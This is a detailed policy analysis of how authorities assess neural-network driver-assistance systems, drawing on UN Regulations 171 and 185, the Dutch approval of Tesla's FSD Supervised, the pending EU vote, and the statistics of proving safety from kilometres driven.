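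D may be low in practice. Yang, Ding and colleagues estimated that lane displays in production cars missed more than half the time when markings were hard to perceive. Recognising an unfamiliar scene is probably harder.

Some dangerous scenes may not look unusual. PlanT 2.0 failed at simulated roadworks without cones, which look more like an ordinary road than roadworks with cones do. A monitor that measures unfamiliarity might therefore score the more dangerous version lower. Conversely, a network may drive well past a carnival float it has never seen.

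False alarms are a problem because errors are rare. With one network error in 25,000 hours, there are 1.5 million minutes of driving for each error. A monitor that detects 90 percent of errors and gives a false alarm in one minute out of every 10,000 would produce about 150 false alarms for every error, so only about one alarm in 170 would be justified. Someone who drives 300 hours a year with the system would get a false alarm about every seven months and a justified one about every 93 years, and would have little reason to take an alarm seriously.

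The proportion of justified alarms falls as the controller improves. If the network made a tenth as many errors and the monitor stayed the same, only about one alarm in 1,700 would be justified.

An uncertain monitor is more useful if it changes how the car drives. When it flags a scene, the car could slow down, tighten the steering limit or shorten the time the driver may look away. A false alarm would then mean a few seconds of slower driving. The manufacturer could reserve audible warnings for the monitor's highest scores.

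Even a perfect detector may not give enough warning, because it can only judge what the camera can see. If the camera can first make out an odd arrangement of lines from 80 metres away, the car reaches it in 2.2 seconds at 130 km/h and 3.6 seconds at 80 km/h. Drivers in the real-car tests described earlier took 2.72 seconds on average to respond to a takeover request. If a patch of shadow makes the network swerve as soon as it appears, the driver gets no warning at any speed.

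Under Regulation 171, the system must aim to detect its boundaries and warn the driver with an appropriate lead time. Because the system only has to aim at detection, a manufacturer could meet this requirement with a reasonable monitor of this kind, even though the monitor misses some scenes.

The monitor's lead time would be harder to justify. For comparison, a hands-off car under the 01 series must give at least five seconds' notice when it detects that the driver's hands will be needed. A monitor based on the current camera image would often give less notice than that, although a map of known roadworks could provide enough. An authority could reasonably accept a short warning if the steering limiter also gave the driver time to correct the error. It should not accept the monitor as satisfying the lane-marking rule, which applies whether or not the car has given a warning.

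### What Regulation 185 adds

The UN has already written a regulation based on safety cases, but it covers cars that drive themselves. WP.29 adopted the first global rules on fully automated driving in June, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). They include UN Regulation No. 185 and a parallel global technical regulation for countries such as the United States that do not use the UN's type approval system. The United Nations (2026) notified governments of Regulation 185 on 30 July, and it counts as adopted after six months unless more than one fifth of the treaty's parties object.

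The global regulation sets no single numerical pass mark and took about ten years to finalise, according to the law firm Sidley's briefing *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). Japan's representative told WP.29 in March that both drafts rely more on the manufacturer's safety management, its safety case and monitoring in use than on strict pass/fail tests (GlobalAutoRegs, *Automated Driving Systems*, 2026). China is preparing a national regulation based on the global draft, with additional and more detailed provisions.

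The American regulator NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) summarizes the global draft's requirements for the driving itself, interaction with users, safety management, test environments, the safety case and monitoring after deployment. The table compares the draft's main requirements with those of Regulation 171.

| Subject | Regulation 171 | Regulation 185 |
|---|---|---|
| Driving task | Assistance within declared capabilities | The whole driving task in normal, critical and failure situations |
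| Standard of safety | Overall risk no higher than with a manually driven vehicle | At least the level of a competent and careful human driver |
| Central argument | A safety concept and an analysis of hazards and faults | A safety case |
| If the system cannot continue | The driver takes over | The system brings the car to a safer state if no user takes over |
| Safety management system | Required | Required, with a safety policy, clear responsibilities and training plans |

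A safety concept explains how the design is meant to keep the car safe, while a safety case must also argue from evidence that the design succeeds. For a learned controller, this is the most valuable difference between them, because the manufacturer would have to state a claim such as "at most one error in 25,000 hours" and support it with evidence.

Copying the requirements of the newer Regulation 185 into Regulation 171 would leave out the claim that is hardest to support, which is about drivers who have used a supervised system for months. The safety case for a supervised system needs evidence about these drivers, while a system that drives itself must handle its own errors.

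GlobalAutoRegs lists a July 2025 paper from the European Commission to the task force that amends Regulation 171, titled "Audit of DCAS vs ADS: What to carry over from ADS draft regulation?" According to GlobalAutoRegs's summary, by April 2026 the draft 02 series contained comprehensive safety management requirements, controllability requirements for complex situations, and validation by several methods, including physical tests and monitoring in use. These clearly overlap with the newer ADS regulation, though the summary does not mention a safety case.

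In May 2026, the United Kingdom also proposed an amendment to the two earlier versions that would require a manufacturer to demonstrate at least every three years that its safety management system still complies, according to GlobalAutoRegs. This would identify a company that had let its procedures lapse, but it would not measure how its cars drive.

### Interpreting the new regulation

A separate document will explain how to apply Regulation 185, with guidance on evidence and examples but no new obligations, according to GlobalAutoRegs. The drafters worked through nearly 60 requested changes in summer 2026. GRVA then sent the text to WP.29 for discussion in November and possible adoption in March 2027 (GlobalAutoRegs, *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation*, 2026). The regulation could therefore take effect about two months before its guidance is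 final.

Under one proposed passage, as summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, manufacturers should explain how they have determined and applied the standard of a "competent and careful human driver". They may compare the system with a model of a reference driver, define good behaviour directly, or combine the two, and the guidance does not rank these options. Consumer Reports (2026), an American consumer organisation, had warned NHTSA in February that comparison with a hypothetical driver is insufficient without objective criteria. The guidance leaves much of that problem unsolved, since two manufacturers could compare their systems with different drivers and both claim to meet the standard.

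According to GlobalAutoRegs, the United Kingdom pointed out in September 2026 that some of the regulation's requirements have no matching provision for assessing them, and that some of its assessment provisions have no matching requirement. An authority that used the regulation as a template for supervised cars would need to fill those gaps.

Learned controllers remain a problem even here. Japan raised end-to-end systems with the drafting group in October 2026. It liked that they are flexible and depend less on detailed maps, but was concerned that their decision-making is hidden, their behaviour is hard to reproduce and the causes of an accident are hard to find. It proposed first identifying the issues, then considering whether such systems need their own requirements, and only then amending the text. The group responsible for the second phase has until January 2029 to deliver its drafts.

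That month, the Netherlands proposed instead that manufacturers have an AI management system covering data, model development, testing, changes and monitoring. This would regulate AI through the company's processes rather than through AI test procedures specific to each product. It would give assessors a clear set of records to inspect and fill the gap on training data in Annex 3. But a well-run company can still produce a network that steers the car out of its lane, so in the lane-keeping example, the audit would support the claim about data much better than the claim about performance.

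### Can an authority trust the argument?

A manufacturer writes its safety case to obtain approval, so it has a motive to select favourable evidence. Chen and colleagues note that companies sometimes use Goal Structuring Notation to document decisions they have already made. The notation shows how the claims connect but offers little guidance on whether the evidence is good enough. Consumer Reports feared that, without independent evaluation, safety cases in the United States could become "unreviewed self-attestations".

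That danger is smaller under type approval because an authority examines the documents and witnesses tests before the car goes on sale. Some danger remains, since the authority still works largely from the manufacturer's material. Defeaters are a partial remedy, but a manufacturer may choose only those it can easily refute, so an authority could add several of its own. In the lane-keeping example, it might propose that the network depends on cones and require the manufacturer to test it at roadworks without them.

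Assessors also need a way to judge each claim, and *Assessing a Safety Case* (2026) proposes one for automated driving. Assessors examine how well the evidence supports each claim in two domains, one of which is procedural support, and use the results to judge the credibility of the whole case. It is sensible to look at procedures separately, because a written rule that engineers must keep training and test roads apart is evidence of a policy, but an assessor still needs to check the recordings to see whether the engineers followed it.

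The authorities' expertise is a more serious difficulty. The British and German governments admitted in 2025 that authorities lacked a frame of reference for auditing AI development. Regulation 185 has a paragraph on the competencies of approval authorities. When Switzerland asked about the paragraph's scope in January 2026, the British representative said that it applies only to the authority granting an approval. GlobalAutoRegs records no objection to that reading. Other countries would therefore have to rely on the competence of the authority the manufacturer chose.

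Governments have begun to share experience through a workshop on applying Regulation 185, which first met on 15 October 2026. Canada, France and Japan co-chair the workshop, which will run until November 2028. Qualifications for authorities and technical services are also an open issue in the UN's separate work on virtual testing, according to GlobalAutoRegs.

A well-designed safety case can reduce the expertise an authority needs. Almost any competent software assessor could check the steering limiter, and a statistician could check the error rate without understanding neural networks. The claim about data needs a specialist, so an authority with few specialists could reasonably give more weight to the limiter and insist on a stricter limit.

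Measured performance includes errors from unknown causes, since an error counts whether or not anyone can explain it. This partly answers the remaining objection, that a safety case can't put a number on risks nobody has thought of. But a test programme will miss causes that are absent from its sample. Chen and colleagues accept that the range of driving conditions is too large to test completely and that many safety arguments are statistical.

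Indirect measures can help with rare events. In October 2026, the European Commission told the drafters of Regulation 185 about a study of indicators that might reveal danger before a crash. The study used the SHRP2 dataset of American drivers, including 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. When one crash and one stretch of normal driving were chosen at random, ranking them by distance to the vehicle ahead rated the crash as more dangerous about 88 percent of the time, and ranking them by time to collision did so about 83 percent of the time. These indicators concern following other vehicles, and the equivalent for lane keeping would be the time remaining before the car reached the lane marking. A manufacturer could record that on every drive without knowing why the car had drifted.

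A manufacturer can also estimate how much it has not yet seen. Suppose it records 10,000 encounters with roadworks, sorts them by their combination of cones, signs, markings and light, and finds 50 combinations that appear exactly once. The Good–Turing estimate, a standard method in statistics, puts the chance that the next roadworks will show a new combination at:

50 / 10,000 = 0.5%

A car that passes ten roadworks per 1,000 hours would then meet a new combination about once in 20,000 hours. If the network failed every time, these failures alone would exceed the safety case's limit of one error in 25,000 hours. If it failed one time in ten, they would account for an eighth of that limit.

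The estimate depends on how people sort the recordings. A manufacturer that ignored cones would count fewer combinations and probably find fewer that appeared only once, so its data would seem more complete than it was. An authority can test for this by asking the manufacturer to re-sort the same recordings into categories that the authority chooses.

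## What evidence did the Dutch authority accept for Tesla's system?

On 10 April 2026 the RDW approved Tesla's "FSD Supervised" for Dutch roads. According to heise online's *Tesla's FSD approved in the Netherlands* (2026), no other European country had previously allowed the system outside test drives. The RDW relied on its own tests, on data from Tesla, and on the argument that strict driver monitoring keeps the system safe. It has published few of the results, so outsiders can't check most of the argument.

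### A type approval with exemptions

Article 39 of the EU's vehicle approval law, Regulation 2018/858, covers new technology that is incompatible with existing rules. *ADAS L2 developments*, by two RDW officials (Gouweleeuw and Mostert, 2026), sets out its conditions. The manufacturer must explain why the technology conflicts with the rules, describe measures that make it at least as safe as those rules require, and supply test results that prove this. If the application meets all these conditions, the authority has to grant the approval. The approval is valid at first only in that authority's country, but other countries may recognise it.

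Regulation 171 still applies to everything the exemptions don't cover. The RDW compares the system with the current regulation, identifies the exemptions the system needs, and assesses the evidence for each. Tesla requested five exemptions from the 01 series. *Article 39*, Tesla's online collection of evidence, lists each exemption with its supporting studies.

| What Tesla asked to do | Some of Tesla's evidence |
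|---|---|
| Start manoeuvres and omit hands-on requests on motorways | 99% fewer minor collisions during lane changes than in manually driven Teslas |
| Do the same on other roads | 95% fewer minor collisions across 214 million lane changes |
| Start manoeuvres whatever the driver's detected state | Only 0.6% of 513 million lane changes came within seven seconds of an eyes-on request |
| Exceed the regulation's limit on lateral acceleration | 55–75% fewer events at or above 3 m/s² than in manually driven Teslas |
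| Exceed the detected speed limit in certain cases | At or below the median speed of surrounding traffic in 98% of high-speed cases |

Tesla sought approval for hands-off manoeuvres away from motorways, which even the 02 series, the next version of the regulation, will not permit.

Tesla's figure of 0.6 percent for lane changes soon after an eyes-on request amounts to about three million manoeuvres that the 01 series would have blocked. They took place in North America, with the monitoring system Tesla uses there.

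Tesla says its system "already rarely exceeds" the threshold for lateral acceleration. That is hard to accept away from motorways, where, according to Tesla's own European figures, its test cars recorded 39,693 events at or above 3 m/s² in 130,511 miles, or about one every 5 kilometres. Many were presumably ordinary turns at junctions, and customers driving manually recorded more than three times as many per mile. If the limit on lateral jerk still applies, this exemption makes little difference to the sudden steering error in the earlier example. The car would still reach the lane marking in about a second, because its acceleration passes 3 m/s² only shortly before it gets there.

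These are the exemptions Tesla requested, and the RDW's April and June statements do not list the ones it granted. Traficom (2026), the Finnish transport agency, gives more detail about the approval. It confirms that the driver may take their hands off the wheel and that the car may adapt its speed to other traffic when the detected speed limit is uncertain or inaccurate. It also says individual exemptions were necessary because current law does not fully fit an end-to-end system.

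### How the RDW treated the neural network

Gouweleeuw and Mostert give two reasons why an end-to-end network may not meet all of Regulation 171. Engineers sometimes cannot practically hold it to specific limits in real driving, and traditional tests have a repeatability problem. Tesla similarly argues that its network plans a path by "continuous probabilistic optimization", which does not fit deterministic rules.

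The argument about limits needs some qualification, because a separate limiter can cap the network's steering. The difficulty must be that a fixed cap would sometimes prevent sensible driving, and Tesla complains that the regulation blocks "intuitive and safe actions". That complaint is about how useful the limits are, and an authority can reasonably demand evidence for it.

Neither reason concerns the lack of a complete failure list. None of Tesla's five requests mentions the hazard analysis in Annex 3 or the rule against unintentionally crossing a lane marking. Tesla's only request about the paragraph containing that rule was to exceed its acceleration limit. The RDW therefore seems to have approved a learned controller under the ordinary lane-marking rule and the ordinary audit, which supports the reading that Regulation 171 does not require a complete list. The individual exemptions that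 Traficom mentions leave some doubt about this.

In the RDW's procedure, assessors audit the manufacturer's safety management system, examine the safety concept and the simulation tools, test the car on a track and on public roads, and then review the safety concept again. Gouweleeuw and Mostert also list a "driving behaviour exam" and "proving statistical relevance". The exam resembles a driving test for a person, in which the examiner judges behaviour and does not need to know how the candidate thinks.

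The two officials do not mention inspecting the training data or changing scenes to find out what the network depends on, and neither did the RDW in its public statements on the approval. The RDW may have done both in confidence. Traficom raised the underlying problem more directly, saying that a deep learning system may struggle in situations it has not been trained for.

### The RDW's tests and Tesla's data

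In June the Dutch transport minister answered parliamentary questions about the approval, and the RDW then described its evidence in *Explanation of the type approval of FSD Supervised*. According to the RDW, the assessment lasted more than 18 months. Its staff carried out over 1,000 test runs with their own equipment, and testing on tracks and public roads took more than 3,000 hours. The conditions included busy city traffic and extreme weather.

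The RDW did not say how it divided the runs between lane keeping and the system's other functions. A thousand runs is far more than the handful that Annex 4 requires for any single test, but if they were spread over roundabouts, junctions, lane changes, pedestrians and bends, there might be only a few dozen for each situation.

The authority also used data from 1.8 million kilometres driven in Europe with the system, which is a short distance for measuring rare crashes. Its specialists checked how Tesla had collected the data and independently reviewed the statistical analysis. Electrek (2026) reported Tesla's own figures at the time of approval: 1.6 million kilometres, 13,000 ride-alongs with customers and 4,500 track scenarios. The two distances probably come from different dates.

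The RDW compared the system with data from the most recent Tesla models without FSD Supervised, a sensible choice because those cars have the same automatic emergency braking and other safety features. Tesla also compares its system with its oldest cars, which lack such features, and reports 71 to 90 percent fewer major collisions. Compared with newer Teslas driven manually, the reduction is 40 to 69 percent, depending on the type of road.

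Those collision figures come from customers in North America, who drove nearly two billion miles with the system in 2025. However, the RDW said in its April statement that the American and European versions are not comparable, and in June it described only European data. It is unclear how much weight, if any, the RDW gave to the North American data, which is the largest body of evidence.

Tesla's European evidence comes mostly from its own trained operators:

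- **Road driving.** Test cars covered 793,000 miles in eight countries without a collision that Tesla attributes to the system's performance.
- **Fixed routes.** In six cities, the cars passed more than 99 percent of some 230,000 encounters with features such as traffic lights and crossings. The pass rate at roundabouts was 98.9 percent of 6,974 tests, which implies about 77 failures. Tesla classes none of them as safety-critical.
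- **Emergency braking.** Tesla's summary gives 77 to 97 percent fewer activations than in manually driven cars. Its detailed table shows a reduction of only 70 percent on urban collector roads and a slight increase on local roads, although the local figure rests on just 37 activations.

A further weakness of the comparison with manual driving, which Tesla acknowledges, is that its fleet-wide studies do not control for weather, light, traffic density or the difficulty of the situation. If drivers switch the system on when driving is easy, it will look safer than it is. Tesla therefore describes the results as associations, not proof of cause. *Germany backs EU approval of Tesla's driver-assistance software* (Stan, 2026) reports that experts who examined the method for Reuters said Tesla's study gives no evidence for the company's claim that the system saves lives.

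None of Tesla's summaries of its eight studies gives a rate of unintended lane crossings, the figure that matters most for a learned lane keeper. Collision rates are a poor substitute because a network that often drifted over the lane marking could still have a low collision rate if drivers kept correcting it.

The RDW may have better figures. In June it gave no results, pass marks or error rates, explaining that manufacturers share commercially sensitive information during type approval. Earlier, responding to a message from Tesla about the expected approval date, it had said that it normally does not comment on applications because such information is market-sensitive. Market sensitivity is a weaker reason once a car is on sale. An authority could publish the number of lane crossings per 1,000 hours without revealing how the network works.

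### Driver monitoring as the main safety argument

In April the RDW said that continuous, strict monitoring of the driver made the system "safer than other driver assistance systems". In June it again gave monitoring as the reason but called the system "at least as safe" as the others. It did not explain the change. The later wording is closer to the legal test, since Article 39 requires only equivalent safety.

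The published comparison does not establish either claim. To compare the system with other assistance systems, the RDW would need data from people using them. It described the comparison cars only as recent Teslas without FSD Supervised, and did not say whether their drivers were steering manually or using Tesla's simpler lane keeping. For hands-off driving in a town, the relevant comparison under Article 39 would be a similar system with the driver's hands on the wheel.

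The approval depends heavily on the driver. Jukka Juhola, a senior specialist at Traficom, called the driver's monitoring and intervention the system's "primary means of risk management". The RDW says sensors check that the driver's eyes are on the road and that the hands are available to take the wheel. Drivers who remain inattentive temporarily lose use of the system.

Such monitoring makes a driver more likely to see an error but doesn't give them more time to correct it. Traficom points out that Tesla warns in its owner's manual that the car may suddenly make unexpected manoeuvres or mistakes. A driver whose hands are off the wheel must first reach for it, possibly while it is turning, and some Teslas have an unusually shaped wheel that may be harder to grip.

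Tesla's European evidence on driver attention is also weak. Its test drivers made at least one relevant check, such as looking in a mirror, before more than 90 percent of lane changes. Tesla concludes that the system does not make drivers complacent, but these drivers were trained operators whose job was to supervise the car. Yousif Al-Ani of Thatcham Research, a British vehicle assessor that has tested the American version, told WardsAuto that long periods of capable driving by the system can give drivers a false sense of security and make it difficult for them to take back control.

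### ETSC's questions

Six days after the approval, ETSC sent the RDW nine questions. It cited American research that found no convincing evidence of safety benefits from assisted driving beyond those of crash avoidance systems already mandatory in the EU. The table groups the questions from ETSC's *Questions on RDW’s Approval of Tesla FSD Supervised* (2026) and lists them beside public statements by the RDW and Tesla.

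| Question | Public answer |
|---|---|
| What is the evidence of benefits beyond those of mandatory safety systems? | The RDW named its comparison group but gave no results |
| How does the car judge that hands are available, and how well does the monitoring work? | The RDW described the monitoring only in general terms |
| Did testing cover other EU countries? | Tesla drove in eight European countries; the RDW did not say where its own road tests took place |
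| Which version of Regulation 171 applied? | Tesla sought exemptions from the 01 series |
| How will the RDW monitor the system in use? | Tesla must report monthly instead of annually |
| Did the RDW consider American investigations into poor camera visibility and ignored red lights? | It had said only that the two versions are not comparable |
| Did testing cover driving at night? | Tesla's fixed routes did; the RDW did not mention darkness |
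| How did the RDW assess overreliance after weeks or months of use? | It did not address this in its June explanation |

The most serious unanswered question is about overreliance. European customers did not have the system before April, so the RDW could not have observed how they behaved after months of use. It could have studied American customers, but their cars have different software and monitoring. The 24 million kilometres that Dutch customers had driven by June came after the decision.

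In September, ETSC urged regulators to reject EU-wide approval because drivers could set the car to exceed speed limits, according to Bhattacharjee's *Tesla Faces Crucial Dec. 15 EU Vote on Self-Driving Tech*.

### Speeding and icy roads

Nordic officials had similar doubts about speeding. Dagens PS, a Swedish business site, described emails that Reuters had obtained. Hans Nordin of the Swedish Transport Agency was surprised that the system could exceed the speed limit. Juhola asked colleagues whether Tesla was really proposing hands-free driving on icy roads at 80 km/h. A Danish official, Frank Schack Rasmussen, was more positive and said the car had performed very well in Copenhagen's rush hour.

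As first approved, the system let drivers set a margin of up to 50 percent above the detected limit, or 45 km/h in a 30 km/h zone. Traficom noted that the car would not drive at the higher speed continuously, because it still adapted to the situation. Tesla argued that drivers needed the margin when the car misread a sign, and that a car keeping strictly to the limit could disrupt faster traffic. Lautier writes in *Tesla : fini le pilote automatique à 150 km/h* that a Belgian pedestrian safety group reported speeding on 55 percent of the 30 km/h stretches it tested.

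Speed also affects lane keeping. A bend that requires 1.5 m/s² of lateral acceleration at the speed limit requires 1.8 m/s² at 10 percent above the limit and 3.4 m/s² at 50 percent above it. A car that used the full 50 percent margin could therefore exceed the regulation's ordinary limit on lateral acceleration in a fairly gentle bend.

Germany's transport ministry and Tesla agreed on a margin of 10 percent, and Tesla also offered to drop the name "Full Self-Driving". The RDW approved both changes on 3 November. Tesla Mag's *De +50 % à +10 %* (2026) reported that the margin now resets to zero whenever the driver starts the car. The RDW called these changes minor and kept the approval in force. It had accepted the 50 percent margin seven months earlier, so the reduction seems to be due more to pressure from other governments than to new test results.

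In a letter obtained by Reuters and described in TechCentral.ie's *Tesla's Christmas wish*, Sweden's Transport Administration opposed EU approval unless Tesla removed the system's ability to exceed speed limits.

A second set of changes followed on 16 November. The car now warns inattentive drivers earlier, and inattention during a manoeuvre counts as a full violation. According to UA.News, drivers must also hold the wheel when driving above 130 km/h where such speeds are legal. The update partly addresses the objection to manoeuvres that begin while the driver is looking away, but it penalises the driver and may not stop the manoeuvre.

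It is less clear from public sources how the question about ice was resolved. In June Traficom said cars with the system had managed difficult weather in tests, but it was still examining sudden loss of stability on slippery roads. It also questioned overtaking on winding two-way roads because, according to Tesla's manual, the system does not work optimally on roads with sharp curves. Finland recognised the approval in November. None of the changes the RDW announced that month specifically concerned slippery roads, although the second update included a revised driving model, according to IT之家's *特斯拉欧洲版 FSD 再加安全限制*.

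### The Ford and BMW approvals

Other companies had approval for hands-off driving in Europe before Tesla. Ford got an Article 39 approval for BlueCruise, which lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on motorways. BMW's approval combines hands-off motorway driving with automated lane changes. Electrek therefore described Tesla's claim that no other vehicle can do this as misleading.

The precedents are only partial, because both approvals cover only motorways, which have no junctions or pedestrian crossings, while Tesla's also covers towns. Authorities had already used Article 39 to approve hands-off driving in Ford's case, but that does not establish how they should assess an end-to-end network on a city street.

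### The vote on EU-wide approval

The RDW has asked the European Commission to extend the approval to the whole EU. National experts in the Technical Committee on Motor Vehicles vote on the request, which needs support from at least 15 of the 27 member states, representing at least 65 percent of the EU's population. The committee discussed the system in May, June and October without voting. Its draft agenda for 15 December lists the request "with possible vote".

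By mid-November ten countries had recognised the Dutch approval: Belgium, Croatia, Czechia, Denmark, Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania, Slovakia and Slovenia. Italy joined them later that month. Germany has not recognised the approval nationally, but its transport minister, Steffen Bilger, supports approval at EU level.

France had refused to authorise the system as it stood. It then commissioned road tests from UTAC, a French testing organisation, which ran them in August and September. AutoSpies' *BREAKING! France Flips To Yes* (2026) reported that the transport minister, Philippe Tabarot, announced on 4 December that France would vote in favour, citing the tests and the technical changes Tesla had made at France's request.

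Even with France's support, the outcome is not certain. The Netherlands, the 11 countries that have recognised its approval, Germany and France would together provide 14 yes votes and represent roughly 62 percent of the population. One more large country, such as Spain or Poland, would meet both conditions. A small country would bring the number of states to 15 but could leave the population share just short of the threshold.

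Accounts differ on what would follow a failed vote. The RDW said in November 2025 that without a majority the exemption would remain valid in the Netherlands and other countries could decide for themselves. The Danish road authority, cited by TechCentral.ie, says that if the EU rejects the request, the Dutch approval would lapse after six months and countries would have to withdraw the approvals that depend on it. The two statements may describe different outcomes, since failing to reach a majority in favour is not necessarily a formal refusal.

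If the Commission authorises the approval, it must also adapt the ordinary rules to the new technology. Traficom expects this to take about two years, after which other manufacturers could use the technology without their own exemption.

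## What can distance driven on the road prove?

Before approving Tesla's system, the RDW had data from 1.8 million kilometres of European driving, and by June 2026 Dutch customers had driven about 24 million more. Distance is attractive evidence for a learned controller because the record includes crashes from any cause. But dangerous events are rare, so showing that their rate is low takes a lot of driving.

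### The rule of three

Suppose that harmful events occur independently, at a constant average rate of r per kilometre. The chance of driving n kilometres without one is:

P(no events) = e^(−rn)

By the 95 percent standard used for the track tests, a clean record rules out any rate that would make this chance less than 0.05. Setting e^(−rn) to 0.05 gives rn ≈ 3, so the highest rate that remains plausible is about:

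r = 3 / n

Under the rule of three, if no event occurs over a given distance, the upper limit on the event rate is about three divided by that distance, at 95% confidence. After 1.8 million kilometres without an event, the limit is one event per 0.6 million kilometres. After 24 million, it is one per 8 million.

Whether these limits are reassuring depends on the type of event. The table gives the distance cars must drive without an event of that type to show that the event's rate is no higher than a chosen benchmark.

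| Event | Benchmark rate | Distance needed without one |
|---|---|---|
| Airbag crash | One per 5.7 million km | 17 million km |
| Lane crossing that the driver fails to prevent | One per 6 million km | 18 million km |
| Fatal crash | One per 200 million km | 600 million km |

The airbag benchmark comes from Tesla's count of 2,229 airbag crashes in 12.6 billion kilometres of manual driving in Europe, in cars with modern safety features. The lane-crossing benchmark is the invented claim from the safety case above, one crossing in 100,000 hours, converted to distance at an average of 60 km/h. The fatal rate is a round figure that is roughly right for western Europe.

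The 1.8 million kilometres driven before approval were too few for any of these. A system exactly as dangerous as manual driving would have a 73 percent chance of covering that distance without an airbag crash. The 24 million kilometres driven by June could support a claim about airbag crashes or lane crossings, if somebody counted them. They provide almost no evidence about deaths, since ordinary drivers would have an 89 percent chance of covering that distance without a fatal crash.

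### What counts as an incident

The RDW reported that Dutch customers had driven the 24 million kilometres "without any relevant incidents", but did not define the term. *Tesla’s Self-Driving Software Just Beat Human Drivers in the Netherlands* (Tesla North, 2026) gives Tesla's own figures for almost the same distance, which include three collisions, all away from motorways. The RDW may have considered them too minor to be relevant, or blamed other drivers. If they count, the 3 in the formula becomes 7.75, and the limit weakens from one event per 8 million kilometres to one per 3 million. An authority should define the event before it sees the record, because it could otherwise settle on a definition that leaves the count at zero.

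Tesla's definition of a collision could also exclude some fatal crashes. Tesla counts an event if an airbag or similar restraint deploys, or if the impact changes the car's speed by at least 8 km/h within 0.15 seconds. If a two-tonne car hits a cyclist at 50 km/h, and the rider and bicycle together weigh 100 kilograms, the car slows by only about 2.4 km/h. Such a crash could kill the cyclist without meeting either condition. An authority assessing a lane keeper that might drift towards the edge of the road would therefore also need police or hospital records.

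A record of no collisions does not show that the collision rate is close to zero, as Tesla's motorway figures illustrate. EVwire (2026) reported no collisions in 41.9 million kilometres on motorways in five European countries up to 26 July 2026, which gives an upper limit on the rate of one per 14 million kilometres. Four weeks later the total was three in 65.5 million kilometres, according to *Tesla opens its FSD Supervised evidence dashboard* (Alvarez, 2026). The best estimate was then one per 22 million kilometres, which is well below the July limit, so the system had not necessarily got worse.

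### The driver's part in the record

Crash totals measure the driver and the controller together. If drivers stop 99 of every 100 dangerous errors the controller makes, one harmful event per 8 million kilometres is compatible with a dangerous error every 80,000 kilometres. A good record may therefore worsen if drivers become less attentive.

The early European record comes from drivers who had little experience with the system. By June, nearly 40,000 cars had driven 24 million kilometres, an average of about 600 kilometres each. By late August, about 70,000 users had averaged about 1,500 kilometres. In the IIHS study described earlier, drivers' habits changed over a month of use, so many of these drivers may have been more watchful than they will be after a year.

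Tesla's trained test operators had no collision in Europe that the company attributes to the system. However, operators in the same programme also drove 3.1 million kilometres manually to collect training data, and Tesla lists no collisions during that driving either. A clean record from drivers this careful is therefore weak evidence about the software.

The best evidence against growing driver complacency comes from North America. Between 2024 and 2025 the distance driven with the system rose about 4.5-fold, and Tesla says drivers switched it off less often. Yet crashes that set off an airbag fell by 43 percent per mile on urban collector roads, the busier streets within towns. If drivers had become careless faster than the software improved, that rate should have risen. On motorways the rate rose by 17 percent, but that could easily be due to chance.

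However, an authority that sees only yearly averages can miss changes within the year. On local access roads, mostly residential streets, Tesla recorded four airbag crashes in 27 million kilometres in the first quarter of 2025 and 15 in 21 million that October. The October rate was slightly higher than the rate for newer Teslas driven manually. With so few crashes, the rise may be partly due to chance, and new users or new software could also have contributed.

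### Compared with what?

Regulation 171 uses manual driving in comparable situations as its benchmark. Article 39 requires at least the level of safety that existing rules provide, which points to a comparison with an approved assistance system. A regulator who wants to know what the technology adds would compare the same car with and without it. The choice of benchmark can decide the result, as Tesla's motorway figures for January to October 2025 show.

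| Cars on motorways | Distance per airbag crash | Apparent benefit of the system |
|---|---|---|
| With the system, North America | 13.7 million km | |
| Older Teslas driven manually, North America | 2.5 million km | 82% fewer crashes |
| Newer Teslas driven manually, North America | 7.6 million km | 45% fewer crashes |
| Newer Teslas driven manually, Europe | 13.7 million km | None |

The 82 percent mostly reflects the older cars' lack of modern safety features. The comparison with Europe is instead biased against the system, because manually driven Teslas crash much less often on European motorways than on American ones. The 45 percent is therefore the most useful figure, although it comes from roads and software that the Dutch approval does not cover.

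Tesla has no comparison group made up of cars using its simpler lane keeping, yet drivers without the new system would often use an older one instead of steering manually. ETSC cites research that found no benefit beyond that of mandatory safety systems. That finding could mean that there is no benefit or that the studies had too few crashes to detect one.

### Easy kilometres

By 24 August 2026, Tesla had a large enough European sample for a direct comparison with newer Teslas driven manually, and Alvarez gives the figures.

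| Road | Collisions with the system | Collisions when driven manually |
|---|---|---|
| Motorways | 3 in 65.5 million km | 137 in 578.1 million km |
| Other roads | 9 in 36.6 million km | 490 in 717.6 million km |

Tesla reports that collisions were 4.1 times less frequent with the system, down from 5.2 times in July. Part of this advantage arises because motorways, which are safer per kilometre, made up 64 percent of the distance driven with the system but only 45 percent of the distance driven manually. Manual drivers would have had about 40 collisions over the same distance and mix of roads, compared with 12 with the system. This adjustment reduces the advantage to about 3.4 times, which is still unlikely to be due to chance.

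Differences within each type of road are harder to remove. Suppose that the system has no effect on safety, and that cars crash once per million kilometres in easy conditions and five times in hard ones. If drivers do 90 percent of their assisted driving in easy conditions but only half of their manual driving, the rates are:

With the system: 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 5 = 1.4

Driven manually: 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 5 = 3.0

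The system would seem to halve the crash rate without preventing any crashes. It is realistic to assume that drivers choose this way. Reuters (2026) cites research showing that drivers often avoid assistance systems in complicated traffic where the systems feel unsafe.

The European figures cover April to August for both kinds of driving, so the seasons match. But they include no winter driving, so Finnish officials' questions about icy roads will remain open even if customers drive many more kilometres in summer.

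An authority could reduce these biases by comparing drives with and without the system on the same road, at the same hour and in the same weather. It could also give the system to a randomly chosen half of willing owners and compare all the driving of both groups, whether or not the system was on. Switching the system off in difficult conditions would then no longer improve its record.

### Tesla's public safety claims

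Tesla has made much stronger claims in its marketing than in its submission to regulators. In November 2025 it reported 715 airbag crashes in more than 3.6 billion miles, or one per 5.1 million miles, and compared this with an American average of one per 0.7 million. Tesla North's *Tesla Adds Real-Time FSD Miles Counter With Big Safety Claims* (2025) quotes the resulting claim that the system makes an accident seven times less likely. Executives had earlier put the figure at ten times.

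Reuters asked 11 traffic-safety researchers to review the method, and ten called the statistics misleading marketing. The largest error was in the definition of a crash. Tesla counted its own crashes only if an airbag deployed, but took the national rate from all tow-away crashes, many of which were much milder. When Marco Benedetti, a former NHTSA statistician, repeated the calculation using airbag crashes for both rates, Tesla's advantage fell from tenfold to about threefold.

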